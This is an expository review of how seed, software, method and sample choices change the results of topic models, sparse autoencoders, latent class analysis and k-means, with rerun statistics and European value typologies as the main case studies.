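LDA dates from 2003, but models built on it are still in use. *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) describes the structural topic model as widely used in the social sciences. This model extends LDA by letting topic shares vary with facts about each text, such as the writer's age. BERTopic, a newer method, turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then clusters the lists. Its standard version compresses the lists before clustering them, using a partly random procedure, so a new seed can change its topics too. The rerun figures below are all for LDA, so they don't show whether newer methods are more or less stable.

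### What changes between runs

Mantyla, Claes and Farooq (2018), in *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs*, fitted a 20-topic model 20 times to 271,236 messages in which Firefox developers describe changes to the browser's code. They clustered the resulting 400 topics into 20 sets and measured how similar the topics in each set were. Their preferred measure, rank-biased overlap, compares the ten most probable words of two topics and gives more weight to words near the top of each list. The measure is 1 for identical lists, 0 for lists with no word in common, and 0.51 for the same ten words in reverse order.

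The most stable set, about reversing earlier changes, scored 0.948, and its topics all began with the same five words in the same order. The least stable set scored 0.335 and contained general words such as "update", "add" and "changes". A single model can therefore contain both reliable and unreliable topics. The clustering may partly explain the lowest score, because it did not require one topic from each run and could have grouped leftover topics in one set.

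Rieger, Koppers and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability*, built the one-topic-per-run requirement into their measure, S-CLOP. It pools the topics from R runs and arranges them in a tree by similarity. Ideally, each cluster cut from this tree contains exactly one topic from every run. If t_r is the number of topics from run r in cluster g, the cluster's penalty is

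U(g) = (1/R) × Σ_r |t_r − 1| × Σ_r t_r.

The program cuts the tree where the total penalty is smallest. S-CLOP is 1 minus this total divided by its largest possible value, K(R − 1) for R runs of K topics each. With two runs, each unmatched topic adds ½ to the total and the largest possible total is K, so S-CLOP is the share of topics that have a partner in the other run. The penalty doesn't depend on how similar the partners are, so a high score can include poor matches.

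Rieger and colleagues applied this to 7,657 articles that *USA Today* published between June and November 2016. They fitted a 50-topic model 10,000 times, in 100 sets of 100 runs. A run's average similarity to the others in its set ranged from 0.796 to 0.877, so about 6 to 10 of the 50 topics typically had no partner. They also examined four runs closely, including one picked for its low similarity to the rest. That run had topics on terrorism and on a gender debate with no close counterpart in the other three. Whether an analyst reported these as distinct themes of the election-year coverage could therefore have depended on which run they saw.

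Their remedy is to fit the model many times and keep the prototype, the run with the highest average similarity to all the others. The prototypes' average similarity to one another was between 0.842 and 0.880 when each was chosen from ten runs, and between 0.862 and 0.895 when each was chosen from 50. These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because they compare typical runs only with other typical runs. The best prototype scored 0.902 against other prototypes but 0.877 against the ordinary runs in its own set.

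Using a prototype protects the analyst from relying on an unusual run. But the rule for choosing it ignores how well each run fits the texts, so it will select a poor solution that most runs reach over a better one that few reach. It also tends to discard rare topics, including any that reflect a real minority concern.

Word lists can change even when the model still treats the same texts as similar, and the similarity of texts matters more for grouping writers. Stine and Deitrick (2025), in *The Differential Meaning of Models*, therefore compared texts instead of topics. They fitted LDA to 24,378 album reviews, with ten seeds for each of nine numbers of topics. For every fit, they measured how much the topic shares of 1,000 reviews differed from one another. They compared these patterns across seeds using Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after one pattern is shifted, rotated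 and rescaled to match another. A distance of 0 means a perfect match, and comparisons with random patterns gave distances between 0.92 and 1.

| Number of topics | Mean distance between seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.096 |
| 15 | 0.271 | 0.037 |
| 50 | 0.277 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.259 | 0.024 |
| 200 | 0.249 | 0.016 |
| 500 | 0.321 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0.314 | 0.016 |

The seed mattered most with 5 topics and least with 200, but its effect with 500 was almost as large as with 5. This matters for research on values because analysts often want only a handful of groups. Fits with 100 topics differed from fits with 200 by 0.27 on average, so a new seed changed the pattern almost as much as doubling the number of topics.

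A different corpus and measure gave the opposite result for small numbers of topics. Hecking and Leydesdorff (2018), in *Topic Modelling of Empirical Text Corpora*, studied 6,638 descriptions of the social impact of British university research. They removed some of the texts, refitted the model and compared the topics' top words. The more topics they used, the more the word lists changed. An analyst therefore can't assume that any particular number of topics will give stable results.

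Hecking and Leydesdorff first hoped to replicate a topic model that a team at King's College London had made from these descriptions for an official report. Digital Science, a company that partnered on the report, told them that regenerating the model would be "practically impossible". The texts had since changed, the researcher responsible had left, and the seed might not be known. In their own reruns with eight topics, the top ten words varied but the overall classification was similar, with a Cramér's V of about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that the topic structure is reliable from run to run, though a value of 0.7 still allows many differences in detail.

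They were more worried about the choice of texts, because removing just 50 of the 6,638 could produce very different topics. They had fixed the seed to exclude its influence, but this doesn't fully work when texts are removed, because the program then uses the same random numbers for different words, much as if the seed had changed. Some of the effect they attributed to the missing texts may therefore come from the random numbers.

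Another approach is to remove the random start. Roberts, Stewart and Tingley (2016), in *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data*, examined the many local optima of topic models. According to *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018), they advocate a spectral initialization, which calculates the starting topics from the texts without any random step. *Computer-Assisted Text Analysis for Social Science* (2018) notes that this method needs a lot of data and that its assumptions can lead to topics that are harder to interpret. Because the method also makes every rerun identical, researchers can no longer use reruns to find other solutions that fit about as well.

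### Runs that agree with one another but not with the truth

Real texts have no list of true topics, so a rerun study of them can measure only whether the runs agree. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) therefore generated artificial texts from topics they had defined. They used five ways of distributing probability over words. For each, they generated 50 corpora from the same ten topics, drawing new texts each time. Each corpus had 1,000 texts of 100 to 300 words and a vocabulary of 1,000 words. They fitted LDA to each corpus 50 times with different seeds, for a total of 12,500 fits, all with the correct number of topics.

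They compared topics in three ways: by the complete list of word probabilities, by the set of ten most probable words, and by the order of those ten words. For each corpus they calculated the mean and variance of the similarity scores across fits, and combined them as

Instability = average over corpora of √[(mean − 1)² + variance²].

A value of 0 means perfect and constant similarity. The mean usually affects the value more than the variance does, because the variance of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed ¼. They calculated the value once for the similarity between the first fit and the other 49, which measures repeatability, and once for the similarity between every fit and the true topics, which measures recovery. The table shows whether the fits were closer to one another or to the true topics.

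| How a topic distributes its probability | All word probabilities | Top ten words | Top ten in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet, parameter 0.0001 | One another | One another | One another |
| Dirichlet, parameter 0.001 | One another | One another | One another |
| Narrow bell curve over neighbouring words | One another | One another, by less | About equal |
| Wider bell curve over neighbouring words | One another | One another | One another |
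| Equally over its own separate block of words | One another | The truth, slightly | The truth |

In most comparisons, LDA runs matched each other more closely than they matched the true topics. The exception was the last kind of topic, where no two topics share a word. There, the top ten words and their order matched the truth at least as well as they matched other runs, but the full word probabilities still matched other runs more closely. This exception is hard to interpret because, with 1,000 words and ten topics, each topic has 100 equally probable words, and the result depends on how the program orders ties.

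Part of the gap between repeatability and recovery is unavoidable. All 50 fits use the same texts, so the same chance variations affect all of them, such as a word appearing more often than its true probability would suggest. Even with an excellent fitting method, the fits would match each other more closely than they match the true topics.

The artificial topics are also unlike those in ordinary writing. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.0001, two words drawn from the same topic are identical about 91% of the time. Most of the vocabulary is therefore never drawn, and the researchers had to insert the missing words. As a result, most of a topic's top ten words hardly occur, which makes the list hard to recover. The simulation shows that runs can agree on inaccurate topics, but the size of its gaps between agreement and accuracy would not carry over to real survey answers.

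Magsarjav and colleagues also tested whether repeatability can help choose the number of topics. They fitted models with 5 to 20 topics and usually found a minimum, plateau or visible change in instability near the correct number, ten. The signal was weakest for the wider bell curve. On a collection of more than 18,000 real newsgroup posts in 20 categories, the top words were most repeatable with about 20 topics, but the complete probabilities were most repeatable with 13, the smallest number they tried.

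### Sparse autoencoders and what people reward

Researchers now use sparse autoencoders, which are related to topic models, to list what people reward when they compare AI responses. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of numbers that represents a text or the internal state of a language model, and rebuilds it from a few entries, called features, in a learned dictionary. People or language models then describe each feature in words by looking at examples that activate it, much as analysts name topics. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), for instance, found a feature for ethical considerations, such as privacy and respect, that is associated with human approval.

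In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether these features reappear with a new seed. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 33,000 features, on the same internal states of the small language model Pythia 160M, in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the input weights and the output weights, where 1 means the same direction. They found that 42% of the features were shared. With 131,000 features and a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia data, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight.

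Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good predictor of where it would activate. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same feature.

Other settings gave more stable features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies with high overlap used smaller dictionaries and a different rule for keeping the number of active features low. In their own tests, both choices increased overlap.

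In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2, changing only the initialization. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. With more training, the share of these unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

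The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the model's internal space. Shared rewards have a similar problem, since different columns can describe the same predictions. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues created data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that features can be unstable because they share a plane, but not that this explains all the unstable features in real models.

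They also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, as a null model. The share of stable features fell sharply, but automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well. Comparing seeds therefore revealed a lack of learned structure that would have been missed from the descriptions alone. K-means, however, had agreed perfectly between starts on correlated answers that contained no groups, so how useful a seed comparison is as a warning depends on the method.

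The closest application to values is *What's In My Human Feedback?* by Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026). For each pair of AI responses, they subtracted one text's numerical representation from the other's and trained an autoencoder with 32 features on these differences. A language model described each feature, and a regression estimated how it changed a response's chance of being chosen, with length held constant. Preferences differed sharply across the seven data sets. Refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points on the comparison site LMArena, and emphasizing sustainability lowered it by 34 points in the Community Alignment data. They also fitted separate weights for individual annotators, which other researchers could use to form groups.

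Movva and colleagues validated the features in three ways. In predicting choices, the features achieved 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. At least one active feature matched the annotator's own explanation in 60.4% of cases, against 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful. These checks show that the features are informative and understandable, but they don't establish seed stability, because another seed could produce a different list that also passes them.

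The overlap between runs on preference data can't be inferred from the figures for language models either. A dictionary of 32 features is about 4,000 times smaller than the one for Llama, and smaller dictionaries overlapped more in Paulo and Belrose's tests. But Movva and colleagues use a training rule called BatchTopK, which Gerasimov and colleagues found less stable than most alternatives. Measuring the overlap would require a direct comparison of seeds on preference data. Even if the list of features changed, a single finding could still hold. The regression estimates each feature's effect separately, so the penalty for refusals should stay about the same in any run that finds the same refusal feature. The claim that a particular set of 32 features describes what people reward is much more likely to depend on the seed.

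It is even harder to test whether any such list is correct, because real preference data have no known true decomposition to compare it with (*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, 2026).

### If the model is only a reading aid

Some users of topic models see no need for a unique answer. They use the model as a reading aid, to find texts to look at together, and leave the judgement to a person. *Topic Modeling the Hàn diăn Ancient Classics* (2017), a study of Chinese texts, trained models with 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 topics and welcomed the "interpretive pluralism" that comes from using several at once. Stine and Deitrick likewise suggest that differences between models can provide more information about the texts. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up a model's internal states, not as a complete list of what those states contain.

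This defence works for claims that a reader can check in the texts. If a researcher uses a topic to find forty answers about duty to one's parents, those answers exist whatever the seed. A reader can also confirm that *USA Today* wrote about terrorism, even if the subject had no topic of its own in most runs.

Other claims rely on the model's sorting, and another run could change them. For example, a researcher might report that 20% of respondents care most about security, that nobody mentioned religion, or that the population contains five kinds of people. Reading a few typical answers from each topic would not show which run was right. To defend the 20% figure, the researcher could have people classify a random sample of answers by hand, but then the evidence would be their classification rather than the topic model.

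Even a researcher who uses topic models only for exploration can miss relevant texts by looking at a single run, because other runs might have pointed to different ones. *Words Alone*, an essay on topic models in the humanities, compares a poorly supervised algorithm to a bad research assistant, and suggests that the models may work partly as a placebo that makes scholars more willing to ask large questions. In *TopicCheck*, Chuang, Roberts and colleagues developed a tool for aligning topics across runs. They note that discussion of content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, centres on reproducibility. After comparing 50 runs of a 20-topic model, they recommended considering more than one model.

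Hecking and Leydesdorff accept topic models for organizing a fixed collection of texts but reject them as a basis for decisions such as awarding grants. Giving inferred groups separate weight when training an AI system is also a decision, so their acceptance of topic models for organizing texts does not extend to it.

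## Latent class and clustering models run again on the same survey answers

Most value surveys ask people to choose from fixed answers. Researchers usually look for groups in this data with latent class analysis or a clustering algorithm such as k-means. Latent class researchers usually run the program hundreds of times to guard against local optima, and count how many runs reach the best result.

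### How EM climbs the likelihood

For a model with class shares π_k and class-specific answer probabilities, the log-likelihood is

log L = Σ_i log [Σ_k π_k × P(y_i1 | k) × … × P(y_iJ | k)],

where y_ij is person i's answer to question j. It is a negative number, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the model makes the observed answers.

EM starts from random class shares and answer probabilities. The E-step then uses them to compute each respondent's probability of belonging to each class. Suppose class A starts with 60% of the population and probabilities of 70%, 60% and 80% of answering yes to three questions, while class B starts with 40% and probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50%. For a respondent who answers yes, yes, no, class A gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.0504 and class B gives 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.024. The respondent's probability of belonging to class A is therefore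 0.0504/(0.0504 + 0.024), or 68%.

In the M-step, the program re-estimates the classes and counts this respondent as 0.68 of a person in class A and 0.32 of a person in class B. If p_ik is person i's probability of belonging to class k, the new values are

π_k = (1/N) Σ_i p_ik and P(yes to j | k) = (Σ p_ik over those who said yes to j) / (Σ_i p_ik).

The two EM steps together never lower the likelihood, and the program repeats them until the gain is negligible. EM can therefore stop at a local maximum, and the starting values determine which one. Analysts then usually assign each person to their most probable class.

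*Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Latent Class Models For Contingency Table Data* (Fienberg, Rinaldo and colleagues, 2007) discusses a tiny data set for which the likelihood of a two-class model has seven maxima. The data could be the answers of 40 people who name the value they care about most in private life and in politics, choosing each time from freedom, equality, security and tradition. Four people choose freedom both times, and likewise for the other three values. Two people choose each of the twelve mixed combinations. Three solutions tie for the highest likelihood, and each splits the values into two pairs, with freedom joined to equality, security or tradition. The other four maxima are local and separate a single value from the other three. Their log-likelihood is only slightly worse, at −110.15 instead of −110.10. Real answers are rarely so symmetrical, but they can come close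 to such a tie.

*Maximum likelihood estimation of the Latent Class Model through model boundary decomposition* (2017) shows how to compute the maximum likelihood exactly for three yes/no questions and two classes. No general method solves the equations for larger models, so researchers rely on restarts. *hyreg2* (2026), which presents a latent class package for the statistics program R, still advises using them. The algorithm in *Item selection by Latent Class-based methods* uses more starts when there are more classes, because extra parameters tend to create extra local maxima.

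### How many starts reach the best value

Wang, Sundstrom and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing clustering methods in physics education research*, published an unusually full record of their random starts. They asked participants in a US conference for women and gender minorities in physics which of 13 sources, such as family, classmates and faculty, had supported them during their studies, and analysed 567 sets of yes/no answers. The program, Mplus, ran 200 random starts for a few steps, then continued the 100 with the highest likelihood. For models with four or more classes, where few runs agreed, the researchers repeated this with 2,000 starts and continued 500.

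| Classes | Converged, of 100 | Reached the best value | Converged, of 500 | Reached the best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 96 (98%) | – | – |
| 3 | 85 | 81 (95%) | – | – |
| 4 | 40 | 18 (45%) | 113 | 39 (35%) |
| 5 | 37 | 1 (3%) | 87 | 9 (10%) |
| 6 | 31 | 4 (13%) | 53 | 10 (19%) |
| 7 | 24 | 1 (4%) | 41 | 1 (2%) |

With two or three classes, nearly every converged run reached the same value, so a better one probably doesn't exist. Mplus had already dropped the less promising half of the starts, so the percentages don't measure the chance that a single random start succeeds.

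Wang and colleagues report that agreement rates rose for all four models in the larger second batch, but their figures show a rise only for five and six classes. With five classes, the best value in the first batch, which only one run had reached, was also the best in the second, where nine runs reached it, so a value that appears only once can be the right one. With seven classes, the second batch found a better maximum (about −3,527 instead of −3,529), but again in only one run, and the smallest class grew from 10 people to 17. The table does not rule out an even better seven-class solution. If one continued run in a hundred finds the true maximum, a batch of 100 will miss it 37% of the time and a batch of 500 less than 1% of the time.

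None of this weakens the three-class model that Wang and colleagues finally chose. But counting matching likelihoods can miss differences between the classes, as the example of the 40 people shows. Every run that reached −110.10 would count as a success, although the runs would divide the four values in three different ways. To rule out such differences, an analyst has to compare the classes themselves across the best runs.

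The maximum can be hard to find even with a very large sample. Song and Hong (2026), in *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas*, analysed a million AI-written life stories of fictional Koreans, recording which of five media activities each story mentioned. They began with 500 starts, of which Mplus continued 125, then doubled both numbers to confirm the result. With four classes, nine of the 250 continued runs (under 4%) reached the best value. With five classes, only one did. The researchers warned that the five-class solution might be unstable, and chose four classes partly for this reason.

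### Changing the software

Users of k-means have often had less protection against local optima. In 2003 Steinley analysed 2 real and 810 simulated data sets and concluded that the k-means results from commercial packages were most likely only local optima. None of the packages offered a reasonable way to try other starting values, so he wrote his own routines.

Yin and colleagues ran each program 30 times on 162 data sets with known groups, and also compared results between seven toolkits: MATLAB, mlpack, R, scikit-learn, Shogun, TensorFlow and WEKA. Besides k-means, they tested Gaussian mixtures, the counterpart of latent class analysis for numerical scores, which programs also fit with EM. The table shows the number of data sets, out of 162, on which accuracy varied significantly. Each range gives the lowest and highest counts across toolkits or pairs of toolkits.

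| Algorithm | Between runs of one toolkit | Between two toolkits |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, same random starts in every toolkit | 141–153 | 0–48 |
| K-means++ | 111–157 | 15–141 |
| Gaussian mixture | 123–153 | 104–146 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 63–71 | 53–58 |

When all toolkits received the same starting centres for k-means, they mostly agreed. MATLAB and TensorFlow gave the same results on every data set. The exception was R, which differed from each of the others on 39 to 48 data sets, probably because its default settings stop the algorithm early. With k-means++, where each toolkit drew its own centres, MATLAB and TensorFlow differed on 124 data sets. Most of the disagreement between k-means programs seems to come from how they choose starting centres and how many sets they try, rather than from the algorithm itself.

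The counts in the first column probably exaggerate the problem. Hierarchical clustering uses no random numbers, yet the test found significant variation between its runs on more than 60 data sets. *SmokeOut*, a companion study of the same toolkits and data by Musco, Yin and Neamtiu, reports that hierarchical clustering gave the same result in every run. The significance test may therefore be detecting rounding errors.

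On the 1984 votes in the US House of Representatives, where the known groups are the two parties, k-means with random starts had an adjusted Rand index (ARI) between −0.02 and 0.54 in most toolkits. The scores were close to one of two values, so depending on the start, the groups either recovered much of the party division or were unrelated to party. For a Gaussian mixture fitted to measurements of crabs, TensorFlow's scores ranged from −0.005 to a perfect 1.

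Two programs can also be stable across seeds and still give different groups. On a standard data set of iris flowers, scikit-learn's Gaussian mixture scored 0.90 in all 30 runs and MATLAB's scored 0.56 in all 30, so changing the seed in either program would not have revealed the difference. Across all algorithms, Yin and colleagues found 1,776 comparisons in which the worst run of one toolkit was more accurate than the best run of another. Sometimes a single setting was responsible. WEKA's k-means++ never scored above about 0.4 on a set of DNA sequences that the other toolkits grouped perfectly, and WEKA's developers traced this to the program's default rescaling of the data.

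These results have two limits. Most of the data sets come from outside the social sciences, and their known groups, such as diagnoses, may not form compact clusters. On a typical data set, even the best of 30 k-means runs had an ARI of about 0.07. The software also dates from about 2018, when scikit-learn by default kept the best of ten k-means++ runs. That default scored 0.54 on the House votes every time. The current default of a single run could be less stable than these tests suggest.

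Switching to another method can change the groups even more than switching toolkits. Wang and colleagues also analysed their students with k-modes, a version of k-means whose centres are the most common answers in each group. The plot used to choose the number of clusters indicated two with some seeds and three with others, and the researchers chose two. Their published cross-tabulations give an ARI of 0.49 between the k-modes and latent class groups when both methods form three groups, but only 0.07 when both form two.

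The choice of method also affected the conclusions about the students. In the three-class model, non-binary students were more likely to be in the class with broad support, including from gender-inclusive groups, than in the class with good professional support but little from such groups (odds ratio 2.71). The two k-modes clusters showed no significant difference.

### Choosing the number of classes

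Adding a class normally raises the best likelihood, so analysts subtract a penalty for complexity. The two most common criteria are

AIC = −2 log L + 2p and BIC = −2 log L + p log N,

where p is the number of parameters and N the number of respondents. The analyst prefers the model with the lowest value. For the physics students, a third class lowered −2 log L by 101 and added a BIC penalty of 89, a small net improvement. A fourth lowered it by 40 for the same penalty, so BIC favours three classes. Two other criteria were lowest at two classes, and a bootstrap test, which simulates data from the smaller model to see whether the gain could be chance, supported four.

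Simulations show how often such rules find the right number of classes. Padgett and Tipton (2020), in *Identifying latent classes with ordered categorical indicators*, generated 27,000 data sets with three true classes and ten questions, each with five ordered answers. They varied the sample size, the class sizes and how often people used one of the answers, then fitted models with one to five classes. The table gives the share of data sets in which each rule chose three classes, for samples of 1,000 people, true classes of 45%, 40% and 15%, and one answer that nobody used.

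| Rule | Answers treated as categories | Answers treated as numbers |
|---|---|---|
| BIC | 100% | 0% |
| AIC | 74% | 0% |
| Bootstrap test | 61% | 0% |
| Adjusted Lo–Mendell–Rubin test | 43% | 27% |

The last rule is another test of whether one more class improves the fit. BIC did almost as well in the other conditions with an unused or rarely used answer, never falling below 96% in the reported results. But the task was easy, because each class had a typical answer that its members gave to every question with a probability of 70% to 90%, and the data met the model's assumption that answers are independent within a class. Padgett and Tipton also excluded runs that did not converge, which removed 26% of the data sets in the hardest condition.

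The failure in the right-hand column matters for value surveys, where researchers often treat ratings as numbers. A model for numerical scores assumes that the scores in each class follow a bell curve. If most members of a class choose the top answer, the model may need several bell curves to describe that one class, and the solution with extra classes then scores better on the criteria.

Schmidt, Seddig and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Profile Analysis of Human Values*, faced a similar difficulty with real data. They studied 41,293 European Social Survey respondents, who had answered 21 questions based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, such as security, achievement and tradition. They calculated ten scores per person and fitted models with 3 to 20 classes, using 500 random starts for up to 7 classes, 1,500 for 8 to 17, and 2,000 for 18 to 20. They reported solutions whose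 best likelihood appeared at least twice. A second fitting method, with 100 starts for each model, also found its best solution more than once in every case.

Schmidt and colleagues had dealt with local maxima by the usual standard, but the number of classes remained open. AIC and BIC were still falling at 20 classes, and adding the 20th reduced −2 log L by about 5,800 for a BIC penalty of only 117. A likelihood ratio test first rejected an additional class at nine, which supports eight, but it supported additional classes again at 11 and 12. They chose eight because several measures of cluster quality supported that number and the extra groups made sense in Schwartz's theory.

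The criteria probably kept improving as classes were added because the model did not allow the ten scores to be correlated within a class. Value scores usually are correlated, so more classes were needed to account for the correlation. The profiles fit this explanation. With three classes, one group rated all ten values highly and another rated them all low, which may partly reflect how people use rating scales. From seven classes on, some groups had almost the same profile at different strengths. For example, two of the final eight groups were positive only about values related to growth, one strongly and the other moderately.

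Earlier analyses of the same questionnaire had found five classes after correcting for people's tendency to give high or low ratings throughout. Schmidt and colleagues found fewer classes when they tried such a correction, and they consider it debatable whether analysts should make one. The number of European value types therefore depended on whether analysts corrected the ratings, which they decide before the first random start.

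### Stable classes in a population without groups

Groups that differ only in how strongly their members agree may be slices of a continuum, and rerunning the model cannot reveal this. Suppose each person has a fixed probability of answering yes to any question, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population, so there are no real groups. If the survey has three questions, a quarter of people will answer yes to none of them, and the same share will answer yes to one, to two and to all three.

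A model with two equal classes, whose members answer yes with probabilities of 79% and 21%, fits this population perfectly because it produces exactly the same pattern of answers. In a large sample, every run that reaches the maximum will return nearly these two classes, and an analyst might call them "supporters" and "opponents". Even if 100 of 100 runs agreed, their agreement would be no evidence that either class exists.

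More questions help only if the analyst keeps the number of classes fixed. With five questions, two classes no longer fit this population exactly, but three do: 28% who say yes 11% of the time, 44% who say yes half the time, and 28% who say yes 89% of the time. In general, K classes can reproduce the continuum exactly for up to 2K − 1 questions. As the questionnaire and the sample grow, an analyst who follows the fit criteria would therefore report more and more types in a population that has none. Song and Hong acknowledge that their own four classes "do not guarantee that discrete groups exist".

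## Value and personality types tested on new samples

A value group that reflects only the chance make-up of one sample should disappear when different people answer the same questions. Researchers seldom check whether this happens. Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt (2014), in *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans*, point out that social scientists make nearly all typologies for a single study and never use them again. Their paper is an exception and the most direct test of value groups on new samples.

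### Five value classes in three European surveys

The European Social Survey questions new national samples every two years. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt found five value classes in the 2008 round and later published the result for 29 countries in *Within-and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (2016). They repeated the analysis on the 2010 and 2012 rounds to see whether the classes would reappear. The three rounds had 155,467 respondents from 32 countries, 22 of which took part in every round.

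Respondents read 21 short descriptions of people, based on Schwartz's theory of values, and rated how much each person was like them on a six-point scale. The latent class model treated the ratings as ordered categories and included a term for each respondent's general tendency to give high or low ratings, so that this tendency would not produce separate classes.

| Class | Members' values, compared with the other classes | Share in the three rounds |
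|---|---|---|
| Growth | High on independence, novelty and care for others; lowest on security and tradition, and on success and power | 15–16% |
| Strong Social Focus | Highest on security and tradition, and on care for others | 17–19% |
| Weak Social Focus | Similar to Strong Social Focus, but less pronounced | 26–29% |
| Weak Personal Focus | Lowest on care for others, fairly high on success and power | 22–24% |
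| Strong Personal Focus | Highest on independence and novelty, and on success and power | 15–18% |

Rudnev and colleagues tested for measurement invariance to decide whether these were the same classes each time. Invariance can be full, partial or configural. Suppose that 80% of the Growth class in 2008 said that a person who makes their own decisions was like them. Full invariance requires that figure to be 80% again in 2010 and 2012, and the same consistency for every answer to every question in every class, so that only the class sizes can change. Partial invariance requires this for only some questions. Configural invariance requires only the same number of classes with similar profiles.

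The researchers fitted five classes to all three rounds together and let the round shift the answers to each question within each class. Comparing the two later rounds with 2008 across 21 questions and five classes gives 21 × 5 × 2 = 210 possible shifts. The configural model estimates all of them, the full model sets them all to zero, and the partial model estimates 51 and sets the other 159 to zero. The table shows how much worse the two stricter models fit. The BIC here is a version with a smaller penalty for large samples.

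| Invariance | Shifts estimated | AIC, compared with configural | BIC, compared with configural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 51 | +1,827 | +752 |
| Full | 0 | +4,627 | +3,207 |

(The figures for full invariance follow from that model's likelihood. The paper prints higher ones, apparently by mistake.)

Full invariance clearly failed, but configural invariance clearly held. When the researchers analysed each round separately, the same statistical test indicated five classes every time, and the profiles of matching classes correlated at 0.976 to 0.997 between rounds.

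The case for partial invariance is weaker than Rudnev and colleagues suggest. A likelihood ratio test rejected it, but they accepted it because AIC and BIC rose by only 0.02% and 0.01%. These percentages are misleading because both criteria grow with the number of respondents, and even a large difference is a tiny percentage of a total of nearly nine million. Analysts normally look at the difference itself and treat ten points as strong evidence. By that standard, both criteria favour the configural model. Rudnev and colleagues also chose which 51 shifts to allow by checking which were significant in the same data, so the partial model was not an independent prediction.

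Most of the shifts were small, however. With so many respondents, a test can detect differences too small to matter. About 96% of the differences between rounds were equivalent to 10 percentage points or less. One of the largest was a drop of about 9 points between 2008 and 2012 in how often members of the Growth class endorsed making one's own decisions. A reader would describe the classes the same way in all three years. Comparing their sizes is riskier, as Rudnev and colleagues acknowledge, because a class can appear to shrink when its members merely answer some questions differently.

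The distribution of the classes across countries was also fairly stable. The correlation between a country's class shares in different rounds averaged 0.87. The Growth class was consistently larger in richer countries, and its share correlated with national income per person at 0.91, 0.86 and 0.81.

### Four, five, six or eight types of European

Rudnev and colleagues conclude that the five classes reflect "the natural structure of European societies". Their evidence supports the narrower claim that one model applied to one questionnaire gives nearly the same five classes in any large European sample. Other analyses of the same survey series, by overlapping teams, found different numbers of classes.

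Magun and Rudnev had earlier used k-means on the 21 ratings and found four clusters. *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, a working paper by Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt with almost the same title as the 2016 article, reported six latent classes among 61,299 respondents, mostly from the 2008 round. Schmidt was also first author on the 2021 study that settled on eight.

| Analysis | Method | Correction for high or low raters | Groups |
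|---|---|---|---|
| Magun and Rudnev | K-means on 21 ratings | Not stated in the later papers | 4 |
| Rudnev and colleagues | Latent classes, ratings as ordered categories | A term in the model | 5 |
| Magun and colleagues | Latent classes, ratings as numbers | Each person's average subtracted | 6 |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Latent classes, ten value scores | None in the main analysis | 8 |

Using five classes instead of six changes how Europeans are grouped. In the six-class solution, the largest class held 38% of the population and had only weak preferences among values. The five-class solution has no such class. A class devoted to independence, novelty, success and power held 5% of Europeans in the six-class solution and 15–18% in the five-class solution. The class that combines openness with care for others appears in both, at 10% and 15–16%, and is concentrated in richer countries both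 times. Because this class reappeared with a different model and new samples, the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the typology as a whole.

Both papers chose the number of classes with the Vuong–Lo–Mendell–Rubin test, though an adjusted version of this test did much worse than BIC in Padgett and Tipton's simulation. AIC favoured a sixth class in every round, by between 10,900 and 13,800 points. The total over the three rounds is about 38,000 points, roughly eight times what the model gained by letting every answer shift between rounds. The number of classes is therefore a much greater source of doubt than the four years between the surveys.

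Replication in very large samples is also weaker evidence for real groups than it seems. Ben-David and colleagues showed that when a clustering problem has a single best solution, large samples will keep producing it whether or not the data contain real groups. Each round had tens of thousands of respondents, so close agreement between rounds mainly shows that Europeans' answers had the same overall distribution in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Four of the five classes are strong and weak versions of two opposite tendencies, a pattern that dividing a continuum would produce.

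The Growth class's link with national income doesn't show that the class is a distinct type either. If people in richer countries are on average more open and less traditional, more of them will fall into the class, whether or not a real boundary separates it from the others. Rudnev and colleagues report that the class was more closely related to income in 2008 than any single value was. That makes the class a useful summary, but a summary that combines several values can be more closely related to income than each of them without describing a separate kind of person.

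### How Pew built nine political groups twice

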